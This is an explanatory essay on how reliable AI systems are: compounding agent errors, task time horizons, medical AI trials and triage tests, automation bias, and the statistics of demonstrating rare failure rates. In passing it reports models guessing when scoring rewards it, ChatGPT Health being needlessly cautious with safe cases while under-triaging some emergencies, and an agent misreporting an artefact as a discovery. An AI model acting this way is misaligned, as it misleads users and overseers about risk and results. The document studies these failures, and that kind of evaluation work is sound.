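In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer versions of the language models GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM. The newer models were more accurate overall, but users could not count on a right answer even on the easiest questions. The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

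Later results support the first of these findings. Models far stronger than any that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested still made errors on easy questions in DeepMind's exam, though such errors have become rarer and now occur mostly with images. The trend towards answering everything has not held generally, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-6 Astra both guessed less than earlier OpenAI models. This fits the explanation that models guess when their developers' scoring rewards it. The paper's title is therefore too broad a description of models in 2026. They have become more reliable in several respects, but users still can't assume that a model will get an easy task right.

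### How errors add up over long tasks

A small failure rate per step can become a large one over a long task. If an agent has to get *n* steps right in a row, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing without an error is *p*^*n*.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
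| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

To complete tasks ten times longer at the same overall success rate, the agent must cut its error rate per step to about a tenth. Rojas notes that a model with the leading scores on DeepMind's exam could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compounded. By the formula, a model that is right 96% of the time at each step would fail most tasks of 17 or more steps, and one that is right 98% of the time would fail most tasks of 35 or more.

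METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how an AI agent's success rate falls as that time increases. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half of the time, and its 80% time horizon is the equivalent for an 80% success rate. The agent may need much less time than the person.

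Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple reading of METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success rate on a task of length *t* is then

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth. On this reading, an agent that succeeds half of the time on five-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes.

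METR's first results were close to what Ord's formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a 50% horizon of a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, whereas the formula predicts 93 minutes. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to more than twenty. Agents have also improved since then, so these figures are more useful for understanding how the two horizons relate than for judging what current agents can do.

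If the estimates for Opus 4.5 are roughly right, it failed some short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict, but did better than predicted on tasks longer than its 50% horizon. That would happen if its failures depended on the kind of task as well as the length. Errors in DeepMind's exam similarly clustered in particular families. The Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects did not fall as projects got longer, which also counts against a constant risk per minute, at least outside the software tasks that METR mostly uses. Ord's formula is a useful first estimate when nothing else is known about a task, but someone who knows that an agent is bad at transcribing music should not expect it to succeed just because the piece is short.

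The formula *p*^*n* also assumes that one error ruins the task, which is often false because agents can notice a mistake and go back. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 36.6% to 90.5%. METR attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

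Rabanser and colleagues found more evidence that agents can recover from faults when they introduced artificial ones with a probability of 20%. If that probability applied separately to each of ten tool calls, all ten would work only 11% of the time, and an agent that gave up at the first fault would fail most of its tasks. Most of the agents kept nearly all of their usual success rate. But a broken tool usually returns an error message, which makes the fault easy to notice, and an agent's own mistakes often come without one. In Epoch AI's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its own output limit for a discovery.

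The risk of error at each step can also rise during a task, because mistakes can make later mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models long tasks made up of simple steps and found that the models erred more often when their earlier errors were still in the text they were reading. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

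To recover from a mistake, the agent must also be able to undo it. An agent can repeat a failed search or fix a faulty line before anyone runs the code. But if it refunds the wrong customer, it may be unable to get the money back, even if it notices the error on the next step.

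## Tests and trials in medicine

A medical AI system that misses a cancer can cause a patient's death. Researchers have tested medical AI by itself, in conversation with members of the public, and as a tool used by doctors. Good results in one of these settings have often failed to carry over to another, even when the software and the diseases were the same.

### Examination scores and harmful advice

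Developers often demonstrate a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, where about 60% is a pass. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) reported 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. Google's later Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). Each question describes a patient in tidy prose and lists possible answers, one of which is right. A doctor seeing a real patient has no such list and usually has to choose several actions at once.

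Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark closer to this work in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), and extended it in 2026. They started from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist at Stanford for advice. For these cases they compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three doctors rated each action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that recommending the action, or leaving it out, could do severe harm.

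The researchers tested 24 recent AI systems, mostly in May and June 2026. Their advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Four clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering had the lowest rates of severe errors.

These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing. They may also be somewhat high, because the grading software often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system they tested was therefore better than no advice, which matters to patients who wait months for a specialist.

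The team also altered the cases. For each one, specialists chose ten changes that should not have affected the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model scored lower on the altered cases. An exam with only one version of each question can't detect this weakness.

Harm rates also depend heavily on who judges the answers. *No-Harm-Jury* cites an evaluation in which doctors found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites a study of AI models as judges, whose scores agreed barely more than chance (0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues used their grading software for the easier task of matching each answer to the doctors' list of rated actions. The software agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

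### The source of a 19% harm rate

Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models in one study gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They cite Singhal and colleagues, whose main results for harm are quite different. In that study, clinicians judged answers to 140 questions from the public without knowing who or what had written the answers.

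| Share of answers judged (%) | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Containing inappropriate or incorrect material | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Missing important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |

The 19% figure is probably the 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers that contained inappropriate or incorrect material. This is not a harm rate, because an answer can contain a mistake without endangering anyone. Med-PaLM's harm rate was 5.9%, almost the same as the clinicians' rate.

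That near tie is weak evidence that Med-PaLM was as safe as a clinician, because 5.9% of 140 answers is only about eight, and a single clinician judged each answer. Med-PaLM was Google's adaptation of Flan-PaLM for medical questions. The adaptation cut omissions by two-thirds but slightly increased incorrect material, perhaps because longer answers leave out less but have more room for mistakes. Both models are several generations old, so neither 19% nor 5.9% is an estimate for the chatbots people use in 2026.

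### Emergency advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine tested it within weeks. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their study the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The researchers wrote descriptions of patients and asked it how urgently each needed care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Each description had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

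ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, the result that drew the most attention. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows that this figure comes from 64 answers about only two illnesses. The researchers tested four better-known emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Answers | Not urgent enough |
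|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six emergencies, ChatGPT Health failed 33 out of 192 times, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how often it fails in real emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the illnesses in proportion to how often people have them. ChatGPT Health did show a serious weakness with one kind of asthma attack. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours, and the patient's test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly reassured the patient, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

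ChatGPT Health was also too cautious. When a patient could safely stay at home, it gave the right advice only 35% of the time and otherwise recommended seeing a doctor. Extra information sometimes changed its behaviour for no good reason. In one scenario, a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions that gave only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included laboratory results and vital signs.

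OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, and that it continually updates the model. The researchers did require ChatGPT Health to give its recommendation as a single letter, even where it would normally have asked a question first. But half of the asthma prompts already included the alarming measurements, and in 13 of those 16 the advice was still not urgent enough. OpenAI's point about updates is harder to answer, because the researchers tested the January version, which ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model.

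### Members of the public with a chatbot

Doctors wrote the messages in the ChatGPT Health test, but real patients have to decide what to mention and how to interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as though they were the patient. They then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios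 directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group.

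Information got lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. People then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions on people's final lists were correct 39% of the time, so people did little better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

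The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, more often than real people did, but their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

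The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favored longer lists, and people listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap was at least 12 percentage points for the choice of care level, which does not have this problem. The participants were also not ill and were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone with real chest pain might give a chatbot more detail, or might panic and give less.

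The models in the study are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer chatbot may ask better questions and make its most urgent suggestion harder to overlook. The researchers consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users. A developer could find out by repeating the experiment with a newer model.

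### AI in breast cancer screening

Doctors are better placed than patients to judge an AI's suggestion, and in breast cancer screening AI has clearly helped them. The best evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *The Lancet*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (Lund University).

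| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, did not fall, so AI did not increase false alarms. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

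Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was meaningfully worse on this measure, and they found that it was not.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding additional cancers at screening. If cancers between screenings had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Finding an additional cancer benefits a woman only if earlier treatment helps her, and some small cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that MASAI did not measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis. The trial is therefore strong evidence that radiologists with AI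 find more cancers with less work, but it does not show how many lives this saves.

Results from other trials of well-defined visual tasks are consistent with MASAI's. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which AI highlighted possible growths. This raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, software working without a specialist detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people who did not have it.

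### Doctors who ignore good advice or accept bad advice

AI has helped doctors less with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Wu and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 101 US doctors and a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the Stanford cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors did modestly better when they could use AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chatbot averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own plans.

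The opposite mistake, accepting bad advice, is called "automation bias". Researchers test for it by deliberately giving people wrong AI output. In one such trial in Sánchez's review, a language model's errors misled doctors even though they had training in how AI works. In experiments with medical images, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez considers these studies too small or too limited in design to show how large the effect is in ordinary practice.

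People sometimes let AI errors through because correcting them takes effort. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The task was not medical, but a radiologist with a hundred scans left to read has a similar incentive to let errors through. More accurate AI can make the problem worse, because it is harder to stay alert when errors are rare.

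A trial can find that AI helps doctors even though wrong advice does them considerable harm. Suppose that right advice raises doctors' accuracy by 4 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If a share *w* of the advice is wrong, the average change is

4 × (1 − *w*) − 20 × *w* = 4 − 24*w*

Doctors' accuracy rises by 2.8 points when 5% of the AI's advice is wrong, but falls by 8 points in an experiment where half of it is wrong, even though the doctors are equally likely to accept wrong advice in both cases. An experiment with planted errors is a good way to measure the effect of wrong advice, but a hospital also needs to know how often its own system gives wrong advice.

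Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that doctors need to catch its errors. In one study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during colonoscopies performed without AI before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

### When the doctor and the AI miss the same cases

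Suppose an AI misses 5% of cancers and a doctor working alone misses 10%. If a patient gets further tests whenever either of them raises a concern, a cancer goes undetected only when both miss it:

joint miss rate = AI's miss rate × doctor's miss rate on the cancers the AI missed

| Doctor's miss rate on the cancers the AI missed | Joint miss rate | Missed per 1,000 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as on other cancers | 0.5% | 5 |
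| 50% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 |

Suppose an AI misses 50 of every 1,000 cancers and a doctor misses 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same cancer in 5 cases out of 1,000. If the doctor misses every cancer that the AI misses, that number rises to 50, and the doctor finds no cancers that the AI missed. Their individual error rates are the same in both cases, so a hospital can't tell from separate tests which result it will get.

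A doctor and an AI can both miss a tumour because it is hard for anyone to see. Automation bias can also cause shared misses, when a doctor who would have noticed a tumour becomes less careful after the AI reports nothing suspicious. A hospital can't do much about faint tumours, but it can ask doctors to form an opinion before they see the AI's output, as Sánchez recommends.

Even if the doctor misses every cancer the AI misses, the pair in this example do better than the doctor alone, who would miss 100 cancers in 1,000. Deferring to the AI does harm when the AI misses more cancers than the doctor would. If the AI missed 20% of cancers and the doctor accepted all its conclusions, they would miss 200 in 1,000.

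*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to argue that even a mediocre AI can make work safer. Radpour imagines a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). Radpour considers shared errors the most dangerous case, but expects them to be uncommon when the AI serves as an additional check, since software does not get tired or stop noticing familiar risks. Wu and colleagues' results partly support him, because the doctors and GPT-5.4 made different errors.

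The calculation also assumes that people act on every correct warning, which the doctors in Wu and colleagues' study did not do. In the cancer example with independent misses, the doctor would miss 100 of 1,000 cancers, and the AI catches 95 of those. If the doctor dismisses a fifth of those 95 warnings, 19 more cancers go undetected, for a total of 24 instead of 5.

Acting on every warning also leads to more unnecessary tests. If the doctor and the AI each raise a false alarm for 3% of healthy people, independently of each other, 5.9% of healthy people will be sent for further tests. MASAI avoided such an increase because radiologists, rather than the AI, still decided which women to call back.

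### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

A hospital can't rely on any of these calculations unless it knows how well a system performs on its own patients. A well-known warning is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Epic supplies electronic health records and had built the model into its software. Hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021. On patients from outside the developer's data, the model had an area under the curve of only 0.63, which Sánchez cites as evidence of poor discrimination.

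The area under the curve here is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without. Rabanser and colleagues used the same kind of measure for agents' confidence, and guessing would score 0.5 in both cases.

Suppose a hospital uses a model with an AUC of 0.63 to predict sepsis in 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop it. Assume also that the risk scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, and that the hospital sets the alarm to go off for 20% of patients without sepsis. The model then detects about 18 of the 50 cases and raises 190 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 12 is correct, so nurses have good reason to start ignoring them.

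Distribution shift is one possible explanation for such a result, since hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and how early they order tests. The poor performance was also hard to notice from inside a hospital. A doctor can recognise an absurd alert about one patient, but judging the quality of a risk score requires comparing hundreds of scores with patients' outcomes. According to Sánchez, routine use of the sepsis model had not revealed its decline in accuracy.

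### Why the results disagree

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they gave people different tasks. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had no comparable way to check whether a headache was a migraine or a bleed. AI has helped most where the question is narrow and the user can judge the answer. However, GPT-5.4's results with doctors suggest that stronger models can also help somewhat with open-ended questions.

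The studies also selected their cases differently. The women in MASAI were ordinary participants in a national screening programme, so its rates are a reasonable guide to similar programmes. The ChatGPT Health researchers wrote cases to probe for weaknesses, and the automation bias experiments included deliberate errors. Those designs are efficient ways to find how a system or its users fail, but they provide little evidence of how often they do.

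Sánchez cites an estimate that doctors in the United States make diagnostic errors with about 5% of adult outpatients each year, or some 12 million people. Passing an examination cannot show whether an AI would do better, because the examination compares the AI with a fixed standard rather than with the care patients would otherwise get.

A randomised trial makes that comparison directly. Chance decides which patients get AI-supported care, so the two groups are alike on average in age, health and everything else. A difference in results too large to be luck must therefore come from the AI and the way doctors used it. A trial can also count events that no answer key contains, such as a cancer that appears a year after a clear mammogram. An examination takes an afternoon instead of years and is still useful for rejecting a poor system before it reaches a patient.

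Trials increasingly struggle to keep up with new models. By the time Bean and colleagues' results appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced the models tested in the study with much stronger ones. A hospital can use older software that has been tested in a trial, or install the newest version and rely on evidence about its predecessor. If it chooses the newest version, it can reduce the risk by first running the software on its own recent cases and comparing the output with what later happened to those patients.

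## How much testing a low failure rate requires

A hospital that tests software on its own past cases needs more cases to demonstrate a lower failure rate. For rare failures, the number needed quickly becomes impractical.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tester sees no failures, *p* could still be above zero, but a large *p* would make such a clean run unlikely. By convention, testers rule out any *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest failure rate that remains is the one for which

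(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.01%, or one in 10,000, after 30,000.

The bound is not an estimate. The true rate could be much lower, and a clean run says little about how much lower.

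| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean trials | Chance of 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 74% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester needs about 470 trials, instead of 300, to show a failure rate below 1%.

### One failure in a billion hours

A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single unit. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability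 for Software-based Systems*).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

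Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because each remaining bug is rarer than the last, so it takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take over 300,000 years.

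Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But confirming a failure rate this low takes as much testing as it would for a single program. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, just as some tumours are hard for both a doctor and an AI to detect.

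Testing faster than real time is more promising. By Butler and Finelli's formula, testing would take about 16 months for a program that receives one input a day in use, if each test takes a tenth of a second. AI developers can also run thousands of test questions at once, but somebody has to check each answer, which can take much longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep working. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

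*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting belief is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore also calculated what an observer would have to believe before the test to reach a given conclusion after it. In their example, an observer who concluded from 1,000 hours without a failure that a system had an even chance of lasting a million more must have already put that chance at 46%, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

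One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that prohibited assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without causing a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to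 cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars had driven roughly as far by mid-2026.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. If *H* is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate, the distance needed is

miles = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − λ))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. A death rate 20% below the human rate takes 11 billion miles, and one 5% below takes 215 billion. Less severe events need far fewer miles because they are more common:

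| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large fleet could cover these distances sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their 100 cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would already be carrying passengers, so the evidence would arrive too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

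### Why clean AI tests can mislead

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their cases at random from the ones a system will meet in use. AI testers often don't, and their estimates can be far off even when the test looks realistic. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models under test. The rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a tester who tried only one wording could misjudge the failure rate by a factor of a hundred or more.

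Clustered failures also weaken a test, because they reduce the number of independent trials. Suppose a 300-question test consists of 75 families of four similar questions, and a model always gets a whole family either right or wrong. The test then has only 75 independent trials, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of 4% on the failure rate, not 1%. If the test instead asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model's answers never vary, the bound is about 10%.

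Updates create a different problem because the error-free trials were run on the old version. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the new version for a long time. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 cases a day and its supplier replaces the model every 90 days. Even if staff check all 90,000 cases and find no errors, they cannot show from those cases alone that the error rate is below one in 30,000.

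Checkers can also miss errors. If they notice only half of them, finding no errors in *n* cases gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

### A perfect score on 300 questions

Many AI benchmarks have a few hundred questions. If a model answers all 300 questions on a medical benchmark correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%, provided that the questions are independent and the model has not seen them before. A model with a 5% error rate would get a perfect score about twice in ten million such tests.

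An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 500 errors a year at a hospital with 50,000 patients, even if their cases resembled the benchmark questions. A perfect score on 300 questions also can't show that a model meets a target of one error in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row. And it is only slightly better evidence than a score of 299 out of 300, for which the upper bound on the error rate is 1.6%.

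A perfect score can even be a warning sign, because answer keys contain mistakes, and a model that matches a faulty key on every question may have learned the key's answers, including the wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks because of such mistakes.

### Ways to get by with fewer tests

Simulation lets a car meet the same dangerous junction thousands of times without endangering anyone, but the resulting bound on its failure rate applies to the simulator. If simulated pedestrians never step out from behind a parked van, no number of simulated miles will show how the car responds when one does. Simulated users have a similar weakness. Tests with patients simulated by GPT-4o did not predict which medical scenarios real people would find hard. Even a realistic simulation has to be large to measure rare failures. OpenAI estimates how often its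 models misbehave by testing them in conversations like those of real users, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method loses precision when the behaviour is rare.

Testers can also deliberately choose hard cases. Suppose 1% of a clinic's cases are hard. If a system handles 3,000 of them without failure, its failure rate on hard cases is probably below 0.1%, which would add at most 0.001 percentage points to its overall failure rate. A random sample would need about 300,000 cases to include that many hard ones. But if the system also handles 3,000 easy cases without failure, its failure rate on the other 99% of cases could still be as high as 0.1%, which would add about a hundred times as much to the overall rate. Choosing hard cases therefore saves work only if the testers know where the failures are, and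 KataGo's developers had not expected its trouble with rings.

Less severe events can serve as proxies for deaths. Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer test miles. This works only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. A car that avoids minor bumps but occasionally hits a stopped lorry at full speed would look safe by its crash rate. Crashes are also harder to count than deaths because many go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimate that includes unreported crashes is 382. A company that records every scrape would look worse than it should when compared with the lower figure.

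Evidence from before the test can help too. If an earlier version of a system ran for 9,000 hours without failing, and a new version has run for 1,000, a tester who believes they are equally reliable can count all 10,000 hours, which lowers the upper bound from 0.3% to 0.03% per hour. But that belief needs support, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A developer's good record also supports only modest claims. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the tester began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes.

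### Estimating rare failures of language models

A tester with full access to a language model has an advantage over someone testing a car, because the model's internal calculations give the probability of every answer. Angell and colleagues used this for importance sampling, in which testers make failures more common and then correct for having done so. They altered a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, collected its answers, and weighted each one by

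probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

Suppose the altered model gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and each bad answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. About 50 of every 500 answers will be bad, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Under the rule of three, it would take 30,000 answers without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than that. In the researchers' experiments, which included tests of hallucination, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They tested fairly small models on single questions and relied on another AI model to recognise failures.

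Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model given further training to write secure code. The model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison took. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still have been 0.15%.

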